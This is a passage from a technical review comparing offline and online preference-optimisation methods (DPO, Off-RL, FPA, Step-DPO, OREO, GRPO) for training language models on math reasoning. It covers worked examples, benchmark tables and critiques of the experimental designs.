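With the example's limits of 1.25 and 1.8, the correct solution would keep losing probability under Off-RL. Under FPA with λ = 1, the correct solution would gain probability and the incorrect one would lose it. With λ = 2, both would gain probability for a while. The incorrect solution's forecast would then recover and strengthen the push against it again, an adjustment that a fixed penalty doesn't make.

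FPA cannot prevent damage at the first step. It forecasts by extrapolating the policy's movement away from the reference model, and the policy has not yet moved, so the forecast equals the current probability.

FPA reintroduces a reference model, which Off-RL lacks. FPA's weight on an incorrect solution shrinks as the solution's probability falls below its reference value, much as NPO's weight does in unlearning. A simpler explanation for why FPA works might therefore be that it measures each solution's movement separately, whether or not the extrapolated policy is a good forecast.

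To check the forecast, Oh and colleagues extrapolated from a Qwen3-4B-Base model after 5,000 steps of Off-RL and compared the result with later checkpoints from the same run on MATH500 prompts. The KL divergence between the unmodified 5,000-step model and the 20,000-step model was 12.69. Extrapolation with λ = 2 reduced it to 0.67. The best match to the 10,000-step model was λ = 1, the value expected from steady movement in a straight line. Steady movement would require λ = 3 to match the 20,000-step model, but λ = 2 was the closest of the values they tried.

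So the extrapolation predicts where Off-RL is heading. But in Oh and colleagues' long Off-RL run, accuracy dropped at about 14,000 steps. If the 20,000-step checkpoint comes from that run, or one like it, the forecast resembled a model that had already deteriorated. FPA also changes the course of training, so its own policy need not follow the forecast, which is better seen as a warning of what Off-RL would do.

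### Which changes raised accuracy?

On Qwen3-4B-Base, FPA with λ = 2 raised Off-RL's average over seven tests from 46.26 to 51.77 per cent. The table compares this with other changes to Off-RL on the same data, with one run for each.

| Change to Off-RL | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.26 |
| Learning rate reduced to 80 per cent of the original schedule | 42.73 |
| Penalty on incorrect solutions halved | 45.09 |
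| KL penalty | 48.41 |
| Forecast weights on incorrect solutions only | 47.89 |
| Forecast weights on correct solutions only | 18.56 |
| Forecast weights on both (FPA) | 51.77 |

Weaker updates alone do not explain FPA's gain, since neither a lower learning rate nor a smaller fixed penalty helped. Cutting the penalty further, to 0.3 of its original size, lowered the average to 44.27. Oddly, in a separate search, a learning rate one fifth of the original gave 43.80, better than the run at 80 per cent of the original rate. Results from single runs may vary by more than the differences between some rows of the table.

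In the earlier "correct only" run, low forecasts weakened the upward push on correct solutions, and the model collapsed through a feedback loop. The incorrect solutions kept their full Off-RL weights and pushed the correct ones down further, which lowered the next forecasts. In the worked pair with λ = 2, the ratio of the two weights would fall from 1.14 to 1.10, further below the 1.25 that the correct solution needs. The gradient's length spiked when the model collapsed.

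Full FPA avoids this loop by also weakening the gradient from incorrect solutions. The forecast weights on correct solutions dipped slightly at first, then recovered and rose. The reweighting that ruined the model when used alone now helped, presumably because it strengthened solutions whose probability was recovering.

Reweighting incorrect solutions alone gained 1.6 points over Off-RL, and reweighting the correct ones too gained another 3.9. These scores don't support Oh and colleagues' conclusion that most of FPA's benefit comes from suppressing harmful updates from incorrect solutions. It would be more accurate to say that weakening those updates makes reweighting the correct solutions safe. The two effects depend on each other, so the gain can't be divided neatly between them.

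The KL penalty comes closer to FPA than its average suggests. It cuts FPA's average lead to 3.4 points, and most of that lead comes from GSM8K, where FPA scored 91.6 and the KL run 76.6. On the other six tests, the KL run averaged 43.7 per cent, compared with 39.5 for Off-RL and 43.2, 44.7 and 45.1 for FPA's three runs. The best KL penalty was also the strongest of the three that Oh and colleagues report, so an even stronger one might do better. Simply limiting how far the policy moves may therefore achieve much of what FPA does on harder problems, though with much lower scores on easy ones.

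### How secure is FPA's advantage?

When Oh and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment over three random seeds, FPA averaged 50.93 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.04. Its worst run, at 49.77 per cent, beat the best run of either DPO or Off-RL. Its average gain over Off-RL was 4.2 points, compared with 5.5 in the single-run comparison.

The size of the gain depends heavily on λ.

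| λ | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Off-RL) | 46.26 | 47.38 | 29.67 |
| 0.5 | 46.16 | 47.90 | 30.74 |
| 1 | 48.72 | 49.39 | 30.86 |
| 2 | 51.77 | 48.41 | 30.90 |
| 5 | 47.40 | 47.70 | 29.28 |
| 10 | 47.22 | 45.46 | 29.35 |

Oh and colleagues chose λ on held-out problems rather than on these tests, which guards against picking a value that scored well by luck. They used 2 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1 for the other two models. But on Qwen3-4B-Base, FPA performs about the same as DPO when λ is 0.5, 5 or 10, so a developer who cannot tune λ should not expect a gain of four points.

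The evidence is weaker on the other two models, where FPA beat Off-RL by 2.0 and 1.2 points in single runs. Neighbouring values of λ also gave gains, so a small real improvement is more likely than a lucky run. The comparison with other methods is less fair, because Oh and colleagues tuned λ separately for each model but report searches over the other methods' settings only on Qwen3-4B-Base.

As intended, FPA also kept the log-probabilities of correct solutions close to their starting values, while under Off-RL they fell steadily. Its accuracy remained fairly stable past the point in training where Off-RL's deteriorated. FPA reduced training speed by only about 3 per cent and raised peak memory from 96 to 105 gigabytes. On programming tasks, where correct and incorrect programs also share much of their text, the gain over Off-RL was only 0.65 points across three seeds.

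These results all come from the team that proposed FPA and from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. FPA's effect could depend on the model as much as the NLL term's has. Oh and colleagues also measured only pass@1. If FPA keeps many different correct solutions probable, it should help most when a model gets many attempts at a problem. Measuring accuracy over many attempts would test this.

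## Does marking the wrong step or token help?

DPO, Off-RL and FPA all attach one label to a whole solution. A wrong final answer doesn't show which step was wrong, and the first error may come late in a long solution. Credit assignment is the reinforcement learning term for the problem of finding the steps responsible for a result.

### When shared steps cancel

Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 and packs the rest into bags of 6. How many bags does the baker fill? Two solutions begin with "4 × 12 = 48" and "48 − 30 = 18". The correct one then continues with "18 ÷ 6 = 3", and the incorrect one with "18 × 6 = 108".

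A solution's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. Partway through training, they might look like this:

| | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 − 30 = 18 | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −1 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Incorrect solution | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 |

The first two steps have the same tokens in the same context, so their log-ratios are identical and cancel. The gap is −2 − (−6) = 4, which is also the gap between the third steps alone. The gradients of the shared steps cancel too. DPO therefore pushes the probability of the division up and that of the multiplication down, and affects the earlier steps only through the shared parameters.

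This cancellation requires equal weights on the two solutions. Off-RL weights them separately, so if the correct solution has a normalised probability of 0.9, the incorrect one has 0.6, and their lengths are equal, the shared steps get a net push upwards. If the incorrect solution has the higher probability, the net push is downwards.

Solutions sampled independently rarely share an exact prefix. If the model chooses between two tokens at each position, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two samples agree on the first 20 tokens only about 2 per cent of the time. One solution may begin "The baker makes 48 rolls" and the other "First, 4 × 12 = 48". After the first difference the contexts differ, so the gradients on identical words no longer cancel exactly. DPO then penalises the correct steps in the rejected solution, although its upward push on similar steps in the chosen solution partly offsets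 this.

Many pairs together can still show which steps are sound. Suppose a sound step appears in 90 per cent of correct solutions and 80 per cent of incorrect ones, and each appearance counts as +1 in a correct solution and −1 in an incorrect one. The net push then averages +0.1 per pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 across pairs. The average would need about 100 pairs to be two standard errors above zero. Pang and colleagues made ten pairs per problem in each round, so whole-solution labels contain only weak evidence about a step in any one problem.

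### Replacing the first wrong step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built pairs that share an exact prefix. They prompted the model to number its steps and kept the solutions with wrong final answers. A person or OpenAI's GPT-4 then checked the steps in order, and the first wrong one became the rejected step. Next, they gave the model the correct steps before the error, sampled several continuations, and used the first step of one that reached the known answer as the chosen step. A continuation can reach that answer through faulty reasoning, so a person or GPT-4 may have to check the chosen step as well.

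The Step-DPO loss is the DPO loss with the shared steps moved into the prompt:

L = −log σ(β log[π(s⁺ | x, c) / π_ref(s⁺ | x, c)] − β log[π(s⁻ | x, c) / π_ref(s⁻ | x, c)])

Here c is the correct steps before the error, s⁺ is the chosen step and s⁻ is the rejected one. The loss leaves out everything after the rejected step, so it doesn't penalise later steps that reason soundly from a wrong number. DPO and Step-DPO would have the same gradient on the baker's two solutions, which end at the third step. Any advantage of Step-DPO must therefore come from how it constructs pairs and from leaving out the later steps.

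With about 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised the MATH scores of six models that had been through SFT by between 1.0 and 3.0 points, and the gains were largest for models with 70 billion parameters or more. Lai and colleagues also compared it with DPO on MATH, using 5,000 pairs (accuracy in per cent):

| | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 54.8 | 61.7 |
| DPO | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| Step-DPO | 55.8 | 64.1 |

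On 5,000 test problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1 point. Step-DPO's lead of 0.8 points on the smaller model could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 1.6 points on the larger model suggests a real improvement but isn't conclusive.

The settings may also have favoured Step-DPO. Lai and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, at which DPO barely changed Qwen3-4B-Base in Oh and colleagues' experiments. They set β to 0.4 or 0.5, which is high for whole solutions. At β = 0.5, the DPO weight falls to 0.018 when the log-ratio gap reaches 8. If the chosen response's probability stays the same, a 300-token rejected solution reaches that gap when each of its tokens becomes 2.6 per cent less probable, while each token in a 40-token step must become 18 per cent less probable. If DPO ran with the same settings, it may have stopped learning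 too early.

A step correctly marked as wrong can still contain mostly sound reasoning. In an example from Lai and colleagues, the model needs the remainder of −2505 on division by 12. It adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. Subtracting 12 from 15 would have given the correct answer of 3. Step-DPO pushes down the probability of the whole step, including the valid choice to add a multiple of 12.

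The judge's mistakes also matter, because those that remain in the dataset will tend to penalise sound steps, which is the problem Step-DPO was supposed to solve. If the judge overlooks an error and marks a later step, the shared prefix already contains the error, so few continuations reach the known answer and most of these pairs drop out of the dataset. But if the judge marks a sound step as wrong, continuations easily reach the answer and the pair stays.

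### Other losses on the same step pairs

Math-Step-DPO-10K, the public dataset on which DPO gained 5.5 points with Qwen3-4B-Base, consists of Lai and colleagues' step pairs. DPO and Step-DPO are the same method on pairs with an identical prefix. Oh and colleagues also tried Off-RL and FPA on this dataset. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests, alongside the scores from training on whole solutions.

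| | Step pairs | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.75 | 38.75 |
| DPO | 44.22 | 47.85 |
| Off-RL | 44.84 | 46.26 |
| FPA | 47.27 | 51.77 |

FPA, which weights responses by forecasts of their probabilities, beat Off-RL by 2.4 points on the step pairs. Oh and colleagues conclude that step labels do not remove the need for such weighting, because a correct and an incorrect step can still share many tokens. FPA's lead over DPO is uneven across benchmarks. Nearly half of it comes from GSM8K, where FPA scored 88.1 and DPO 77.9, while DPO scored higher on AMC, 37.4 to 33.8. The gap between DPO and Off-RL is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

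All three methods scored lower on step pairs than on whole solutions. But the step pairs also came from different models and problems, so the lower scores don't show that step labels do harm. A fair test would take one model's solutions to one set of problems and compare training on them as whole solutions with training on them as step pairs.

### Judging a step by what follows

A developer can also assess a step by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer, rather than by whether it is true. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure, called the step's advantage.

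Suppose that after the baker's first two steps, the model divides with probability 0.7 and then succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Otherwise it multiplies and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, because it rarely corrects the mistake. Its chance of success before the third step is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.70. Dividing has an advantage of 0.98 − 0.70 = +0.28, and multiplying has an advantage of 0.05 − 0.70 = −0.65. An irrelevant remark or a slip that the model nearly always corrects would have an advantage near 0.

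Setlur and colleagues look for the "first pit", the step after which the model can be expected to fail, and cut the rejected solution off there. As they added more synthetic problems, standard DPO's performance barely changed, while this per-step version kept improving. It did about as well as training on correct solutions alone would with eight times as much data.

Training on eight times as many correct synthetic solutions would remove only about 27 per cent of the errors on GSM8K and 10 per cent on MATH. These estimates come from the paper's fits, in which the error rate falls in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of synthetic examples.

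Per-step DPO also has a theoretical basis, since Setlur and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights steps by their advantages. *GPO* (2025) states a version of this result for pairs of steps that the reference model samples from the same prefix. In this version, the best policy maximises the steps' average log-probability, with each step weighted by exp(A/β), where A is its advantage. For the baker's problem at β = 0.5, the weights are 1.75 for dividing and 0.27 for multiplying, which raises the probability of dividing from 0.70 to 0.94.

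This result holds only if the labels are sometimes wrong. The division must be preferred with the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(0.28 + 0.65) = 0.72. If the step with the higher advantage is always preferred, DPO's best log-ratio gap is infinite, as it is for whole solutions whose labels are never wrong.

Estimating advantages takes a lot of sampling. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a process reward model, a network that scores individual steps, using at least eight sampled completions per step. Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes at least 80 completions. If these average half the length of a full solution, they contain at least as much text as 40 full solutions.

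The estimates are also least reliable on hard problems. Suppose a developer marks a step as wrong when all eight completions from it fail. If the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time from a sound step, that step will be mislabelled in about 6 per cent of cases (0.7⁸). If the model succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, this rises to 43 per cent.

*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also uses a process reward model, trained without labels from people or GPT-4. It applies the model's scores to every step, not only to the first error.

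### Learning the value of every token

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-step Reasoning*, avoid sampling completions from every step by training a second network alongside the policy. For every point in a solution, this network estimates a value V, the expected reward from there on minus the expected KL penalty. They call the method OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization). If the only reward comes at the end, the best policy satisfies this equation for each token before the last:

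β × log-ratio of the token = V after the token − V before it

A token that ruins a solution lowers V sharply and should therefore get a strongly negative log-ratio. Adding the equations for all the tokens cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the final reward minus the value at the start. DPO depends only on such totals, so if an incorrect solution should have a total log-ratio of −6, its loss is the same whether the steps have log-ratios of 0, 0 and −6 or −2, −2 and −2. OREO penalises deviations from the equation at every token, so it can distinguish the two cases if its value estimates are accurate.

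The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on offline data.

| | Initial SFT model | SFT on correct samples | DPO | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 73.5 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 47.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, MATH | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.2 |

OREO beat DPO by 2.0 to 3.5 points, but better credit assignment may not explain the whole lead, because OREO also uses a squared loss and an explicit KL penalty, and can learn from unpaired solutions. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of credit assignment with a version that applies the equation only once, to the whole solution. On GSM8K this version scored 74.5 per cent, 2.8 points (about 1.7 standard errors) below standard OREO. On MATH the paper reports 52.5 per cent for both versions, but its text describes the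 whole-solution version as worse. One of the two must be a mistake, so only the GSM8K result clearly supports finer credit assignment.

A version that treats each step as a unit did about as well as the token-level version, and slightly better on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated values add noise to training. In *DAPO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that giving a reward only at the end makes values hard to estimate. The value network can still be informative. In one example, its estimate fell from 0.82 to 0.39 after an incorrect sum.

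### Weighting individual tokens

Yuan and colleagues, who named gradient entanglement, suggest a sparse token mask. The model learns which tokens to include in the margin, and a penalty limits how many it includes. In the earlier example of two solutions that differ in one number, the seventeen shared words that followed the number cancelled the correct solution's gain. Masking those words would preserve the gain. But because the mask is trained to lower the loss, it might select a difference in formatting that is easier to learn than the mistake.

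Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, keep every token and vary the penalty on those in the rejected response. Their method estimates how much penalising a token would interfere with learning the chosen response. It takes the inner product of the token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response, and with the average chosen gradient over the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score s_t, and the weight on its log-ratio is

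w_t = σ(−s_t / max |s|)

where max |s| is the largest absolute score in the same rejected response. Scores of 8, 0 and −4 give weights of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. The formula confines every weight to between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the best-protected token keeps more than a quarter of its penalty. The average weight was 0.489, which means that GAW-PO roughly halves the total push against rejected responses as well as redistributing it. Tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1, so an exact shared prefix no longer cancels but gets a net push upwards.

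Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 general preference pairs. GAW-PO scored 70.4 per cent on MATH, against 68.7 for DPO and 67.7 before training. However, GAW-PO's learning rate in this comparison was five times DPO's. When both used the higher rate, they performed similarly at larger values of β, but below β = 0.02, DPO deteriorated sharply while GAW-PO continued to improve.

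To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, they also trained models at β = 0.002, some with a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token and others with random weights. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. Omega 500 is another mathematics test, and HumanEval+ tests programming.

| | GAW-PO | Same weight | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
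| AIME 2025 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Omega 500 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |

Choosing the tokens carefully helped a great deal in programming but made no measurable difference in mathematics, where using a constant weight to weaken the push against rejected responses worked as well. The training data was general, so carefully chosen weights might still help on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Unlike a constant weight, these weights have to be computed first, which took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although a developer can reuse them in later runs.

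## Is the fault in the loss or in the fixed data?

Most experiments so far trained on solutions a model had written before training began. Online reinforcement learning uses a different loss and also keeps sampling new solutions, so when it beats DPO, either difference could be the reason.

Early comparisons of DPO with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, changed both the loss and the data at once. Lanchantin and colleagues cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) as evidence of a gap between DPO and online methods such as PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) ranks the quality of the preference data as the largest influence on the final model, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for the online stage. It recommends PPO with a large reward model. A larger reward model helped considerably in mathematics but made little difference elsewhere, so the quality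 of the scoring is a third difference in such comparisons. Offline and online methods can use the same answer check, which removes this difference.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO in one formula

PPO samples responses from the current policy and gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much higher the reward was than expected. A second network, usually about as large as the policy, is trained to predict the expected reward. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, within a limit. If the limit is 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved 20 per cent in the intended direction since the response was sampled.

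*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use the second network. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73. If only two are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If all the solutions are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero, just as the group would yield no pair for DPO.

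GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. In the OREO experiments, a DeepSeekMath model with the same starting scores scored 82.4 and 47.2 after offline DPO. But the GRPO run also sampled 64 solutions to each problem, drew on about 144,000 problems and used a reward model to score the solutions, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

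To compare such methods, Shao and colleagues write the update from a response in a common form:

(1/|y|) × Σ_t c_t × ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t are the tokens before it, and c_t is the gradient coefficient, which determines whether the update pushes that token's probability up or down, and how strongly. Methods differ in their coefficients and in where their responses come from.

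| | Source of responses | Coefficient, correct solution | Coefficient, incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | initial model | 1 | 0 |
| Online rejection sampling | current policy | 1 | 0 |
| DPO | initial model | σ(−margin) | −σ(−margin) |
| GRPO | current policy | advantage + KL term | advantage + KL term |

Rejection sampling here means SFT on the correct solutions from a set of samples. (The formula divides by length, as Shao and colleagues' version of DPO does. In the original DPO that division drops out and β multiplies the coefficient.)

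DPO's gradient coefficient depends on the pair's margin, whereas GRPO's depends on how many solutions in the group succeeded. Unlike DPO, GRPO also has a KL term that pulls each token separately toward its reference probability, by adding β(π_ref/π − 1) to the token's coefficient. At Shao and colleagues' β of 0.04, this adds 0.36 for a token that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, whether or not its solution is correct.

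The first two rows of the table differ only in the source of the responses, so comparing them shows the effect of fresh data. Shao and colleagues ran both methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The two did about equally well early in training, when the policy still resembled the initial model, but the online version was clearly ahead later. GRPO did better still, but it used a reward model while online rejection sampling used an answer check, so its lead can't be attributed to the coefficients alone.

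### Refreshing DPO's data

In the most direct test for DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the model that writes the solutions. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 50 sampled solutions to each problem.

| | MATH500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
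| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, refresh every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO improved the model on all three tests, but only by about half as much as online DPO. Refreshing every 100 steps was enough to close the gap. The last four rows change order from test to test and lie within 1.7 points of one another on MATH500, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer GRPO to refreshed DPO.

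The paper reports a standard error of 1.1 to 1.6 points for each MATH500 score, but these figures look more like the spread between single attempts at the test. If so, the sampling uncertainty in the average of 50 attempts is only about 0.2 points. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, which could easily explain the small differences among the refreshed methods. It is much less likely to explain why offline DPO finished last of the five trained models on all three tests.

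The DPO loss can do well on mathematics. Online DPO used the same labels from the same kind of answer check as offline DPO, so the certainty of the labels doesn't by itself prevent DPO from learning. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried several changes to the loss with fresh data. They paired every correct solution with every incorrect one, combined this with the GRPO loss, and separately added an NLL term. None made a substantial difference. But with fixed data, replacing Off-RL's weights with FPA's raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average by 5.5 points. The two results come from different models, but they suggest that the choice of loss matters more when the data are fixed.

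Fresh responses help only if the reward measures the right thing. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on general chat prompts, using a reward model to score the responses, the MATH500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0.

### Why DPO and GRPO score alike

In their mathematics runs with online DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues departed from the usual method by refreshing the reference model together with the model that writes the solutions. With a refresh before every step, the policy and the reference model are identical whenever the loss is computed, so every sigmoid weight stays at its starting value of 0.5.

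Online DPO reached its score without the sigmoid weight, using the same unweighted update that Rafailov and colleagues blamed for gibberish in offline training. Fresh sampling can make up for the missing weight. In the earlier worked pair, the incorrect solution had become e⁴⁵ times less probable than under the reference model. Training on a fixed dataset would repeat that solution on every pass, and only a small weight would limit the damage. An online method would almost certainly never sample it again.

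A short calculation explains why this unweighted update works. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p. Averaged over all the policy's responses, ∇log π(y | x) is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Averaged over the correct responses alone, it is ∇p/p, and over the incorrect ones −∇p/(1 − p). DPO subtracts the second from the first, so apart from the constant β/2 its average step is

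∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p/(p(1 − p))

This is the direction in which accuracy on the problem rises fastest. In Lanchantin and colleagues' version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average step is close to ∇p if we ignore the small KL term. On any one problem, the two methods therefore move the model in the same direction on average.

Online DPO and this version of GRPO differ in how much weight they give each problem. DPO's multiplier, 1/(p(1 − p)), is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 11 when p is 0.1. But if the policy makes eight attempts at each problem, 43 per cent of the groups for the harder problem contain no correct solution and so yield no pair, which reduces its multiplier to about 6. Online DPO still puts somewhat more emphasis on hard problems than GRPO does, but their similar scores suggest that the difference matters little.

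If the pairs come from the starting model, the first step of offline DPO has the same average direction as the first step of online training. The two methods separate only as the policy changes. Suppose a model starts with a 40 per cent chance of one kind of mistake and a 2 per cent chance of another, and training changes these to 1 and 8 per cent. The fixed dataset still contains twenty examples of the first mistake for each example of the second, so offline training keeps correcting a mistake that the model has almost stopped making. New samples would contain eight examples of the second mistake for each example of the first.

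The calculation applies to the average of many small, plain gradient steps. A real step uses a few samples for each of many problems and is not guaranteed to raise accuracy on every one.

### Was it only the data?

In the mathematics experiment, the refreshed runs updated both the solutions and the reference model, while the offline run kept both fixed. A fixed reference model lets margins grow, so offline DPO's weights shrink during training. Refreshing the reference model resets them to 0.5. Some of offline DPO's shortfall could therefore come from weaker updates rather than from old solutions.

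AdamW would normally offset much of this fading, but Lanchantin and colleagues' settings largely prevented this. AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, which they set to 0.0001 for mathematics. They also capped the length of the whole gradient at 1, so with 8 billion parameters, a typical entry is at most about 0.00001, a tenth of the constant. The constant therefore makes up most of the divisor, and smaller gradients produce smaller steps. They chose this large constant because it made sudden collapses less frequent, but it may have slowed the offline run more than the others.

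They also used one learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, for all the methods. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO gained only 0.4 points at that rate but 9.1 at 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a separately tuned offline run might close some of the gap. The missing control is an offline run that keeps the old solutions but refreshes the reference model every 100 steps.

The chat experiment avoids the problem with the reference model, which stayed fixed in every run, and the difference was even larger. With a version of GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO won 53.2 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO won 83.1 per cent. This is good evidence that fresh responses matter by themselves. But the runs used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, so offline DPO may have trained on the same pairs as many as 48 times. Online DPO trained on the same prompts just as often,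 but with new responses each time. Some of the gap may therefore come from repeating the same pairs, which a larger offline dataset would reduce.

In mathematics, fresh solutions were not always enough if the reference model stayed fixed. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference model during online DPO, solutions were more likely to shrink to a few words, and accuracy on held-out problems fell as solutions got shorter. This may have happened because the model's shorter solutions were more often correct at the start of training. The refreshed runs used both new solutions and a new reference model, so their success may not be due to the new data alone.

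### Repeated rounds

Long before the refresh experiment, developers ran offline training in rounds, with new pairs for each round. Pang and colleagues ran four rounds with Llama 2, using DPO with an NLL term. Each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference model.

| Round | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | – |
| 1 | 73.1 | 17.5 |
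| 2 | 78.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 81.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 81.6 | 0.5 |

A second round also adds data, so Pang and colleagues ran a single round with twice as many pairs. It reached 74.8 per cent, 3.2 points below the score after two rounds. The difference is about 1.9 standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive evidence for new pairs. As in the refresh experiment, the second round used a new reference model as well as new solutions.

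The gains shrank quickly, and by the last round new samples added very little, perhaps because every round used the same 7,500 or so problems. As a model improves, fewer of these problems yield a pair. The third and fourth rounds also used more random sampling, so they differ from the first two in more than the age of the model.

Most of the improvement came in the first round, which was ordinary offline training on the model's own solutions with the NLL term included. Without that term, DPO reached only 61.8 per cent. For this model, then, changing the loss on fixed data added 11.3 points, and refreshing the data over the next three rounds added another 8.5. Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite for the NLL term with fresh data, which is a reason not to blame only the loss or only the data.

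### Better chosen responses

Besides being stale, a dataset can contain poor responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* examines the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already been through SFT on general preference data. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a separate reward model, and built datasets that differed only in the chosen responses or only in the rejected ones. The table shows some of the results on UltraFeedback prompts, in per cent and averaged over three runs.

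| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected ones moved it by 2.9. On GSM8K the two effects were 1.1 and 1.4 points, both small enough to be due to chance. The conclusion that chosen responses matter more than rejected ones is well supported for chat, but these results don't show that it holds for mathematics.

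The theory behind the conclusion doesn't carry over easily either. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

In chat data, a mediocre answer may be the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another, so the ratio of how often it is chosen to how often it is rejected is finite. When the pairs are built by checking answers, correct solutions are never rejected and incorrect ones are never chosen. The ratio is therefore infinite for every correct solution in the data and zero for every incorrect one, which is the same infinite gap that certain labels produce. Since all the correct solutions have the same ratio, the formula can't be used to tell which of them would make better training data.

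The same paper shows that fresh samples can add little without a good label. In one experiment, the chosen responses were fixed and of high quality, while each rejected response came from the current policy, whatever its quality. This "online" DPO scored 79.7 per cent on GSM8K, and plain SFT on the chosen responses scored 79.5. The average of ∇log π over all the policy's responses is zero, so pushing down samples that were not selected for quality cancels out on average and leaves little more than SFT. In mathematics, the rejected samples are informative because the answer check selects only incorrect ones, whose average ∇log π is −∇p/(1 − p), where p is the policy's probability of answering correctly.

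Replacing part of a fixed dataset with newly sampled responses may also help. Doing this for 10 per cent of the data raised the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2 and the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4. Raising the share to 20 per cent brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were of lower quality, the same change added only 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on AlpacaEval, so new samples did not make up for weak examples.

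### Online methods can suppress correct solutions too

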